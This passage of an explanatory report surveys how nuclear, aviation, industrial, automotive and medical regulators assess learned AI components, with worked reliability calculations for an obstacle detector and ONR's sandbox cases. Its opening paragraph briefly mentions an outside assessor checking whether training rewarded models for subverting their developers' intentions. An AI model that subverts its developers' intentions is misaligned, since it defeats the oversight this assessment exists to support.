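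The dissenting report resembles a set of defeaters, and the plan to pause allows for the possibility that evidence will expire. But the authors, the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among its new processes and described several layers of protection, which partly answers Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism. OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

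## What nuclear regulators accept

Britain has no separate route for approving learned components in nuclear plants. They count as computer-based systems. In its March 2026 study for ONR, Adelard expects operators to justify them like any other such system, through production excellence and independent confidence-building measures.

### The two-part justification

Production excellence means showing that the developer worked to a high standard from the first specification through to the commissioned system. Independent confidence-building measures are checks by people outside the development team. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, adds that these checks should use different techniques from production. The 2008 edition of ONR's guide for inspectors already described a "multi-legged procedure", so the approach is much older than the current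 interest in AI.

Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. A developer can follow every rule and still leave a fault in the program, while an independent team that sees only the finished product can't examine everything. The nuclear companies EDF and AREVA (2012) covered both parts in their safety report for the UK version of the EPR reactor, and included statistical testing.

Developers usually show production excellence by following recognised standards, under which each stage should catch the previous stage's mistakes. For example, a reviewer can compare a design with its requirement and find where the designer misread it. Adelard doubts that this can work for most learned components. Good practice in AI development is unsettled, and a standard could go out of date quickly because developers work largely by experiment. Even a good standard might not help much, because no reviewer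 can compare millions of weights with a requirement.

Adelard still wants developers to keep strict control of the data, the training process and the finished model, since even the order of the training examples can significantly change the result. Somebody else can use records of these to reproduce the network, but not to tell whether it is right.

Independent checks are also harder for a neural network, because passing some tests is weaker evidence about the inputs that weren't tested. Suppose a conventional program must stop a pump when the temperature passes 80°C. Testers can try 79.9, 80.0 and 80.1 degrees, read the code to confirm that nothing else depends on the temperature, and be fairly sure about all the temperatures they didn't try. A network trained to do the same job could pass those three tests and fail at 63 degrees. Adelard notes that AI systems sometimes fail far from the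 boundaries where testers would expect trouble.

Running many more tests is slow because in most applications a person must supply the right answer for each test or judge the component's answer. Developers also often split one collection of data into training and test sets. Good test results then show that the network has learned the collection, but any kind of accident missing from the collection will be missing from both sets.

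### Adelard's verdict

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It calls the problems of specifying and testing AI components "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications.

This is a judgement about methods of assurance, and Adelard does not support it with measured failure rates. Its closing summary claims only that nobody can show that AI components meet the levels expected of conventional technology. This is easier to defend, since a network might be very reliable without anyone being able to prove it. The exception for simple applications could also be important. It might cover a small control network with a few inputs and numerical limits, of the kind that verifiers can already handle.

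In practice, a learned component gets very little credit in a plant's risk calculation. If the plant needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and inspectors gave the component only the credit that ONR allows without a robust justification, about three failures in ten demands, an independent conventional system beside it would have to achieve about 3 × 10⁻⁴. That system would have to achieve 10⁻⁴ without the learned component, so the AI would ease the requirement by only a factor of three.

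Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study, suggests that ONR consider replacing the two-part justification with a more detailed set of claims, each with its own evidence. A developer could then get credit for proving that a network's output never exceeds a limit, without having to show excellence in a training process that has no settled standard. Developers might choose the claims that are easiest to support, so somebody would still have to show that the claims together cover every hazard.

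### Four levels of autonomy

Adelard sorts AI systems by how much they can do without a person. The table combines the levels from its main study with the relative risks from the route map.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information without suggesting an action | Finding plant documents for an operator | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | Pointing out a person on a security camera | Low |
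| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, with some supervision | Controlling the flow through a pipe | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex actions across several systems, with little supervision | A vehicle that plans its own route | High |

These ratings show only how the levels compare with each other, not the absolute risk of a particular system. Adelard warns that a system that only informs or advises could still be very dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision. An information system can also fail by leaving something out, which is much harder to notice than a false statement.

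Advice is harder to check than information because the operator would need to know the reasons behind it. Operators may come to trust a system that does well on easy cases, then follow it in a borderline case where it is much less reliable. Explainable AI is meant to help by giving reasons for each answer, but Adelard doesn't think present methods give explanations that are both correct and understandable to an operator.

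When the system has limited control, engineers have a better chance of listing what can go wrong, since a flow rate can only be too high, too low or badly timed. But a network may react strongly to slight noise in its inputs, which could make a valve open and close repeatedly while the plant is in a steady state. When the system has full autonomy, engineers can't list all the sequences of actions it might take, let alone decide which are safe. A monitor could then respond only once the plant was approaching an unsafe state. Adelard would therefore restrict full autonomy to places where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space, and it wants researchers to develop methods for the lower levels first.

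The route map adds a second scale, based on how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily conventional monitors or people would detect it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard left the frequency of failures out of this scale because it may be very hard to estimate, for instance when inputs are unlike the training data. An operator can use the scale to decide where to be most careful, but not to show that a plant meets a numerical target.

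### When AI could lower the total risk

Despite its verdict, Adelard does not recommend a ban. A component with unproven reliability might still help an operator meet the ALARP test if it removes more risk than it adds. Adelard distinguishes three kinds of benefit: doing something that was impossible before, doing an existing job better, and relieving a person of a dangerous or tedious job.

AI may bring the most benefit where it does something new, such as predicting equipment failures from very large sets of data. But if neither people nor conventional software can do the job, they can't take over when the AI fails, and they may not notice that it has. A conventional system that already does the job can serve as a backup, but it also makes the AI harder to justify, because a small improvement on some inputs is unlikely to outweigh new and poorly understood ways of failing. Using AI to adjust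 settings within limits already shown to be safe, for example to reduce temperature swings as a plant's power changes, avoids much of this difficulty.

In its route map, Adelard suggests that nuclear operators adopt AI in order of increasing risk. They would start with systems that have almost no direct effect on safety, such as those that predict maintenance needs, and then adopt safety-related systems that conventional monitors can keep within limits. They would next adopt systems that are hard to monitor but have a safe state to fall back on, and finally a few restricted safety-critical ones. The schedule allows one or two years for research into gaps, up to about five for regulators to accept the first low-integrity systems, and three to ten before systems in control rooms become justifiable. Adelard drew up the first version of the map in 2021, and in 2026 it judged that the nuclear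 industry was still in the early stages of the first phase.

### The sandbox of 2025–26

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month sandbox that ended at the end of March 2026 and involved the Environment Agency, other regulators and four nuclear companies. The participants built mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements were well enough defined, that the system met them at first, and that it would continue to meet them.

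They studied two uses of computer vision, the inspection of welds and the characterisation of nuclear waste. The waste work covered two separate applications.

| Application | What the AI would do | Performance target | Other checks | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Find defects in radiographs, then decide which need action | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those defects and samples the other films | About £20 million for a typical new plant |
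| Radioactive sludge | Judge from video how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a storage skip | Right on at least two of every three drops | Qualified staff make the decision | £100–500 million |
| Waste sorting | Recognise particular items in mixed waste | No items sent to the wrong category, as at present | A separate gamma detector | More than £400 million if widely used |

ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. Its report is based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position. An independent team would assess any real application.

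The finding is good evidence that ONR will consider such proposals, but much weaker evidence that it would approve them. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them, so it has few fixed rules that a new technology could break. ONR regards this as an advantage over more prescriptive regulation. It says that whether the three applications could meet the safety requirements will depend on their detailed design. The project's stated purpose was also to speed up the safe use of AI, and some of the participants hope to use these AI systems.

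**Weld inspection.** The target of finding 90% of defects is the current industry standard, so the AI would not have to do better than people do now. Developers could demonstrate this by having the system find all of 29 representative defects, since a system that missed one in ten would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. A miss rate of one in ten is a thousand times higher than the lowest failure probability ONR allows for a protection system. It can be tolerable here because a missed defect would cause an accident only if the weld also leaked and other protection failed.

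One network finds a defect and a second decides whether it matters. If their mistakes are independent, each must be right about 95% of the time for the pair to catch 90% of serious defects. Suppose they inspect 10,000 welds, 100 of which have serious defects. At that rate they miss 10, which end up among about 9,900 cleared films. A radiographer who samples 5% of the cleared films would probably find at most one of the missed defects. Sampling could reveal that the networks are getting worse over time, but it would catch few individual defects.

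The developers train and test their networks only on images with defects, so the tests can't show how many good welds the networks would reject. If the networks rejected a tenth of the good welds in the example, the radiographer would have to review 990 films unnecessarily, and much of the saving would disappear.

**Sludge.** The system films drops of sludge and measures how they deform. If it is right about each drop with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about at least two drops in a set of three with probability

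3p² − 2p³.

With p at 0.9, that is 97%. But the three drops are of the same sludge, filmed by the same camera in the same light, so the system could easily make the same mistake on all of them, in which case the figure stays at 90%. The developers have not yet collected the training data. They will probably do so by dropping materials of known stiffness on a test rig, so they would also have to show that real sludge behaves similarly.

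**Waste sorting.** The aim is to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level or non-radioactive waste. People now do this without sending anything to the wrong category, while the AI detects about 80% of the items it should. The gamma detector checks the items the AI picks out, so it would expose a wrong identification. As ONR describes the arrangement, it might not expose an item the AI missed. A miss costs money if unrecognised items go to the more secure store, but it is the error the operator must avoid if they go to low-level disposal.

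### The sandbox's technical findings

The second annex of ONR's report sets out lessons that could apply to other uses of AI. All of them come from networks that learn from labelled examples, do one job and stay fixed after training. ONR considers such networks easier to validate than generative AI, partly because a person can look at a radiograph and check the network's answer.

Good manufacturers produce few defective welds, which leaves few examples to learn from. Developers may have to use artificial images or data from other applications, and ONR wants them to consider this when they first define the system. They must also decide how to balance missed defects against false alarms, and the right balance depends on what other protection exists.

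Operators may buy AI from specialist suppliers, who may not want to reveal their training data or methods. The operator is still legally responsible for safety, so ONR expects operators to know enough about AI to judge what they are buying, and says that the nuclear industry has few people with this knowledge. Operators also need to keep staff who could do the work without AI. A radiographer who is supposed to correct the system's mistakes may slowly become worse at finding them if they examine far fewer films after it is introduced.

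ONR says that not every change to a system requires complete revalidation and wants operators to assess the effects of each one. Adelard thinks that any change to the data, model or training process probably does require it. The two positions are compatible if ONR means changes outside the network, such as maintenance on a camera mount. For retraining, Adelard's stricter rule is safer, since nobody can reliably predict which answers will change.

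ONR also sees early operation as a source of evidence. An operator could begin with strict controls, such as a person checking every item the AI sorts, and relax them as experience accumulates. If the operator uses this experience to claim a failure rate, it must include the AI errors that the person corrected, because those checks won't be there once the controls are relaxed. ONR advises designing plants flexible enough to allow such changes.

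ONR accepts Adelard's finding that research has not yet produced a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have serious consequences. However, it reports signs that careful system design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. The safety case in those applications would depend mainly on the parts of the system other than the AI, as with the monitors and backups described earlier.

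### Other regulators and international bodies

In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. According to ONR's summary, it covers the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life, and documentation of the safety case. The paper uses a diagram with four boxes to classify each use of AI by how autonomous the system is and how serious its failure would be. ONR designed its sandbox to move gradually from the box with low autonomy and minor consequences towards the middle of the diagram.

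In a passage that Adelard reproduces, the three regulators also warn that operators may second-guess everything an AI system does, or assume it is always right and stop checking. They suggest better training, guardrails made from conventional software, and alarms that sound when the system's performance becomes questionable. These are principles, so an operator who follows them all must still produce evidence about the particular system.

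The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI, which covers 2023 to 2027, grades systems by autonomy, much as Adelard does. In the joint paper and the plan, the American position is close to the British one in principle. The two may differ more in practice, because American nuclear rules are more prescriptive and an applicant may have to show how a learned component fits a rule written for ordinary software.

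The IAEA's 2025 report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is broader. ONR describes it as an introduction to present uses, with advice on data, explainability and managing AI systems over their lives. The IAEA was preparing a further document on safety and security when ONR finished its sandbox report. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has organised a RegLab, an international sandbox on AI. Regulators could use such exercises to find where they disagree about the same evidence, which is hard to discover from statements of principle.

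### What plants use now, and what researchers propose

Nuclear plants so far make little use of AI in operation, particularly for safety-related functions. Most current activity involves searching and summarising documents or supporting inspection and maintenance. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, staff use a generative AI tool to search the plant's large archive of technical documents. Adelard notes that many proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where people may have time to check the output before anyone relies on it.

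AI may also enter plants without anyone deciding to use it. Adelard expects commercial products to increasingly contain code written by language models, so an operator who buys a new sensor might install such code without knowing it. The finished program is still ordinary software that an independent team can read and analyse.

Proposals for reactor control go much further, but the evidence for them comes mostly from simulation. The small language model described earlier made single moves of a simulated reactor's control rods in normal conditions. A more cautious proposal in Adelard's route map is a learned trip function with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If the learned function can add shutdowns but never block one, its mistakes can't stop the existing protection from acting.

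False alarms would be the main obstacle. If the network checked the plant once a second and raised a false alarm once in a million readings, it would shut the reactor down needlessly about every twelve days. An operator who could accept one needless shutdown in ten years would need a false-alarm rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per reading. Replaying 30 years of plant records without a false alarm would support a claim to meet that rate with 95% confidence. The records could come from several plants if their normal operation is similar enough, so this requirement looks achievable, but showing that the network also recognises rare accidents would be much harder.

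### Language models in licensing

The sharpest disagreement about AI in nuclear power is over its use in preparing safety and licensing documents. Applications for nuclear licences run to thousands of pages, and supporters of AI hope language models can shorten the work. In 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports for these applications. In Britain, according to ONR, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce highlighted AI's potential in safety assurance. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, including a programme to increase the use of AI and other digital technology.

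Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, specialists in the safety of critical systems, make the opposing case in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. They argue that people who want to automate licensing misunderstand its purpose. Engineers find problems while they work out why a design is safe and answer the regulator's questions, so a tool that produces the licensing documents without that work removes much of the benefit. Khlaaf and Guerra also warn that a language model can make plausible mistakes that are easy to miss.

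Supporters answer that the tools assemble existing material and that people remain responsible for the analysis and check the result. This answer works well for tasks such as finding a document, filling in a standard form or checking that two chapters use the same figure, because a person can quickly see whether the output is right. It is weaker for a safety argument, where a reviewer may have to redo the reasoning to find a flaw.

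Much depends on how well reviewers catch errors when they start from a finished draft. Suppose a report contains 10,000 factual statements, of which a language model would get 1% wrong and human authors 0.5%. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in either version, 10 remain in the model's report and 5 in the human one. If fluent text makes reviewers less careful and they catch only half of the model's errors, 50 remain. The mammography study described earlier suggests that even experts face this danger.

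Adelard's position is closer to the critics'. It doubts that developers can eliminate false but plausible statements from language models and wants the wider system to detect and correct them. Its route map places assistants for writing safety documents among the uses with the least direct effect on plant safety, but warns that unchecked output could significantly affect operation.

Regulators may eventually use similar tools, and ONR is already supporting trials of generative AI in its own work. If an applicant used a language model to write a safety argument and a regulator used another to help review it, both might miss the same errors, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Inspectors could reduce that risk by reading the critical parts of the argument themselves before looking at any AI-generated summary.

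## Standards for learned components in aviation, road vehicles and industry

Nuclear regulators apply their existing rules for computers to learned components. In other industries, standards bodies have been writing documents specifically for machine learning, and several were still unfinished in late 2026. None of the aviation, road-vehicle or general industrial documents described here sets a failure probability for a neural network. Developers who follow them provide evidence about the data, training, tests and surrounding system, and must work out for themselves how often the network may fail.

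This section compares the standards using a hypothetical component, a trained network that uses a forward-facing camera to detect obstacles in the path of a taxiing aircraft, a factory truck or a car. In tests, the network missed none of 3,000 independent, realistic obstacles, which supports a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

### Learning assurance, step by step

SAE International and EUROCAE, in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), point out a gap in existing aircraft standards, which expect reviewers to trace a design back to what the aircraft needs. (The two organisations write aviation standards in America and Europe.)

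The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a planned set of activities for finding errors in the data and training and for showing that the network will work on new inputs. EASA's guidance covers roughly these steps:

1. The developers plan the work and agree with EASA how they will meet each objective.
2. They write requirements for the learned component, starting from the aircraft's safety analysis. The detector might have to find any object taller than 30 centimetres at 100 metres, with no more than one miss in 1,000. They also define its operational domain, such as paved surfaces, daylight and speeds up to 30 knots.
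3. They collect and label data that match the domain, look for conditions that are missing or rare, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
4. They choose the network's design, the training method and the measures of success, and record their reasons.
5. They train the network and compare versions on a separate set of images.
6. They test the chosen version on images that played no part in training, and measure how much its answers change when the images change slightly.
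7. They convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, which may mean storing its weights less precisely.
8. They repeat the tests on that computer and check the component together with the rest of the system.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which descends from requirements to code and rises through the tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, made of two Vs. The first V ends with a network tested on the developers' computers, and the second ends with a network tested on the aircraft's computers. The steps resemble those of AMLAS, but the developers present the results to an aviation regulator under its rules.

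Step 6 is the hardest to do convincingly because it must support a claim about images nobody has collected. EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project partly to study such "generalisation guarantees", and said it would use the findings in its rulemaking (EASA, 2024).

One kind of guarantee relies on the training data alone. In a standard version, the network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than

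√( (d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) ÷ n ),

with confidence 1 − δ. Here d measures how flexible the network is, and it's usually larger than the number of weights. For a network with d equal to a million and 10 million training images, the formula allows a gap of 63 percentage points, so it says almost nothing about whether the detector works. A separate test does much better. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to about 1.4 points at 95% confidence, however large the network is. Even that is far too coarse to show one miss in 1,000, which is why a long run without failures is more useful.

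*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists learning assurance as one of four building blocks in EASA's framework. Another, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when nobody can explain the network well enough, for instance by adding a monitor.

### How much harm a failure may do

European guidance does not yet accept learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Engineers often lower the rigour required of a part by adding an independent second part that does the same job. EASA's 2024 concept paper rules this out within the learned component, so two networks that check each other would not qualify for a role where failure would be more dangerous.

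The joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, has a similar limit. For airborne use, it goes no higher than Level C, which covers components whose failure could contribute to a major failure condition. Developers can't use it if the safety analysis calls for Level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Within the limit, developers must meet more objectives and provide more evidence for more serious failure conditions.

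Suppose the crew of a taxiing aircraft overlooks an obstacle once in 100 flight hours, and the detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the crew and the detector will both miss the same obstacle about once in 100,000 hours. That is the limit for a major condition, so the 3,000 tests would be just enough. The limit for a hazardous condition is 100 times stricter, so the detector would have to detect 300,000 obstacles without a miss.

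The first edition of the standard also covers only supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and only networks that stay fixed after training. SAE and EUROCAE plan to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second edition. The first edition leaves out human factors and information security, which separate groups are working on.

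The committee calls a deployed network "software" that is either correct or incorrect, but also says safety in machine learning depends on performance and accepted error. These statements are compatible only if the requirement sets an allowed error rate. A detector that misses one obstacle in 2,000 would then be correct under a requirement that allowed one miss in 1,000, although any miss could still damage an aircraft. In conventional software, a known input that made the program miss an obstacle would normally count as a fault to be fixed or justified.

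### What EASA has proposed and what it has approved

EASA separately classifies AI by how it works with people. Level 0 covers automated analysis that has no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention during operation. The obstacle detector would be Level 1 if it warned the crew, and at least Level 2 if it applied the brakes.

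In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and include unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, such as aerodromes.

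In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. It took comments on the draft until 12 August. The draft is exploratory, and developers can't yet rely on it to get a pilotless aircraft approved.

EASA cites ED-324 in the proposed rules, as EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes. EUROCAE wants regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which would give developers an accepted way to meet the rules. Publication has slipped. A first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The annual report put publication in the third quarter of 2026. In late October, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December, and expected a report of worked examples by the middle of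 2027.

EASA sets no error rate for the network itself. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. The same rule applies to AI tools that developers use. A network that labels test images may need no approval of its own if a person independently checks every label, but if nobody checks them, the developers must show that it is reliable enough for the job.

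Approvals of learned components are hard to find. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's September 2026 summary describes guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system. Such a detector would be a fairly ordinary application, since the current use cases listed in Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, include camera systems that detect traffic, runway debris and obstacles on drone delivery pads.

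### American and military aviation

The FAA has published principles instead of a detailed procedure. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Developers can assure a fixed network before it enters service, as they do other software. A network that keeps learning would also need assurance during operation.

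The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses, keep existing aviation processes where they work, and draw on industry standards. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for learned components or a date for accepting them. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) contrasts this with the roadmap from EASA, which expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Applicants would have to discuss each project with the FAA. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the agency planned a policy statement asking them to disclose early any use of AI, and expected to be directly involved in AI projects because they are unusual.

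Developers therefore have no standard route to approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, covers methods for checking such systems but finds that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that problems with detailed requirements, and with checking that a network meets them, may create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve these problems without "architectural mitigation", which means protection elsewhere in the system, such as a monitor or backup. For the detector, that might be a radar that triggers its own warning.

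### Sorting industrial AI by its use

IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, contains little guidance on AI. Its software tables list AI as a way to correct faults and recommend against it for SIL 2 and above. In January 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, to fill some of this gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help develop safety functions, and sorts these into six levels of use.

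| Level | Role of the AI | Example on a factory truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions | The detector stops the truck |
| A2 | Part of a safety function, but can't make its decisions | A network warns that the safety scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function, and can make decisions about it | A tool writes the braking code |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function, but can't make decisions about it | A tool suggests extra tests to an engineer |
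| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector steers around obstacles, and a conventional scanner stops the truck if it gets too close |
| D | Outside the safety function and separate from it | A network counts pallets on its own computer |

Level C is easy to underestimate. If the scanner fails once in 1,000 demands and has to stop the truck once a day, it will fail about once in three years. If the detector steers badly and the scanner has to stop the truck ten times a day, the scanner will fail about every 100 days, even though the scanner itself has not changed.

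The report also divides AI technology into three classes, according to how far existing safety methods apply. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing standards. A very small network might qualify if engineers can state exactly what it should do and prove that it does it. For Class II, existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify the properties the component needs and find methods to check them. For Class III, nobody knows a suitable set of properties and methods.

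The obstacle detector is most plausibly Class II. Its developers would consider how it acquires data, learns from them and produces outputs in use. For each stage, they would list the properties needed, such as robustness to changes in light, choose methods to achieve them, and check whether the combination reduces the risk enough. But a sceptic could reasonably put the detector in Class III, arguing that nobody can state every property it needs to recognise an obstacle. If the sceptic is right, the report contains no method for justifying its use to stop the truck.

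TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify that a product complies with it. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to provide them. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three areas of use and says the series also considers how security threats could affect safety. The permitted failure probabilities would still come from IEC 61508. The detector's test results could support a claim in the SIL 2 band, between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, but the developers would also have to justify how they built it.

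### Datasets and safety cases for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in production road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers the limits of sensors and algorithms. Developers must set safety requirements for the AI component, analyse how its errors could cause harm, test it, watch for problems in service, and combine the results in an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the component. The standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate, and unlike ED-324 it has no cut-off based on how serious a failure would be.

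Its most distinctive feature is a life cycle for the dataset. Developers write requirements for the data, design the collection, and then build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset. Suppose the developers of a car's obstacle detector decide that they need 1,000 images of people crossing in dark clothes at dusk. They verify that the dataset meets this requirement by counting the images and checking the labels. They validate the requirement by asking whether those 1,000 images are enough for the network to learn from and for a test to be convincing. The dataset also needs maintenance because streets change. One collected before rental scooters became common might have no images of a scooter lying in the road.

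Developers also have to analyse how flaws in the data could lead to harm. If the people labelling the images skip pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked cars, the network may learn to ignore them. If the same people labelled the test images, that mistake will be scored as correct. Adding more images labelled in the same way would improve the test result without making the car safer, so somebody has to check the labelling rules.

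UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole vehicle. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it excludes ordinary driver-assistance systems. Developers must write a safety case, and an assessor independent of the development team must examine it. The safety case has to address each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a required level of safety, a minimum number of miles driven, or specific tests that the network must pass.

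This freedom makes UL 4600 adaptable, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same vehicle. A developer might also choose an easy target and support it well. UL 4600 partly compensates by requiring "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For example, the car could record each obstacle that its radar finds and its camera misses. If the safety case allows one miss in 1,000, there should be about 10 misses in 10,000 obstacles. Twenty or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so developers would have good reason to think the claim was false, possibly before anyone was hurt.

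Regulators have approved some automated cars, but the approval covers the complete driving function, not a network by itself. In December 2021 Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157. Drive Pilot drives in slow motorway traffic while the driver does something else. The regulation requires such a system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It specifies behaviour, such as following distances, but doesn't set a permitted miss rate for the camera's network.

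### A medical alternative: set the number and run a trial

Medical regulators, unlike aviation regulators, can often have the finished product tested directly on the people it is for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Before running a trial with 900 patients, its developers set targets of detecting at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of those without it. Among patients whose results the researchers could analyse, the system achieved about 87% and 91%.

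A miss rate of more than one in ten would be unacceptable for aircraft brakes, but it was acceptable here partly because many diabetic patients don't get their eyes examined at all, and because the disease usually develops slowly enough for a later test to find it. The trial was possible because the disease is common and experts could establish the correct diagnosis for each patient.

The FDA also allows retraining. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This is more flexible than freezing the network and repeating the full approval, but it works only for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance. ISO has also drafted guidance on managing the risks of medical devices that learn continuously from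 patient data. The first edition of ED-324 would exclude such continuous learning in aircraft.

### One detector under five sets of rules

| Rules | Where the detector could be acceptable | Where it would not be | Where the permitted miss rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA and draft ED-324 | Helping a crew, with a fixed network and no worse than major consequences | If a miss would be hazardous or catastrophic, or the network learns in service | The aircraft's safety analysis |
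| FAA | Wherever the agency accepts the particular case | No fixed cut-off | The aircraft's safety analysis |
| TR 5469 and draft TS 22440 | Stopping a factory truck, if it is Class II and suitable methods exist | Stopping the truck, if it is Class III | IEC 61508 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | In a production car, with sound data and an assurance argument | If the argument fails | The carmaker's safety analysis |
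| UL 4600 | In a driverless vehicle with a complete safety case | In a car whose driver must supervise (out of scope) | The developer's safety case |

The 3,000 successful tests could be enough for the aircraft warning or a SIL 2 claim, if the rest of the evidence were sound, but they fall far short for a car that brakes by itself. In Werling and colleagues' example of a stationary car blocking the lane, the system may react wrongly in at most one encounter in 2 million, a limit 2,000 times stricter than the tests can show. The carmaker would need other sensors, and evidence that they don't fail together with the camera.

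A conventional laser scanner can make up for what the camera misses on a factory truck that travels slowly and can always stop. This is much harder for a car travelling at 70 miles an hour, so the standards for cars depend more on data and argument.

### Is a good process evidence of a low failure rate?

Most of these standards assess a component largely by its development process. Engineers have argued for decades about whether such an assessment can predict how often conventional software will fail.

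Supporters argue that each stage removes errors. Suppose the developers of a program make 100 mistakes. If a requirements review catches 80% of them, a code review catches 80% of the rest, and testing catches 90% of what is left, an average of 0.4 mistakes will remain. Supporters can also point to aviation's good accident record and to the lack of any practical alternative for the strictest targets.

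Critics reply that the calculation treats the stages as independent. Mistakes that survive one review may be the hardest to see, so the next review will catch fewer of them. The accident record also reflects everything else aviation does, including its experienced companies, backup systems and trained crews, so it can't show how much the process in the software standard contributed to safety.

Some direct evidence supports the critics. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (Andy German, 2003) describes British analyses of military aircraft software that had already been through its developers' checks. The analyses found no significant difference in the number of anomalies between Level A and Level B software, although Level A demands more rigorous testing. This is a serious problem for inferring a failure rate from the level. But only a small share of the anomalies had safety implications,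 so the result doesn't show that the process was useless.

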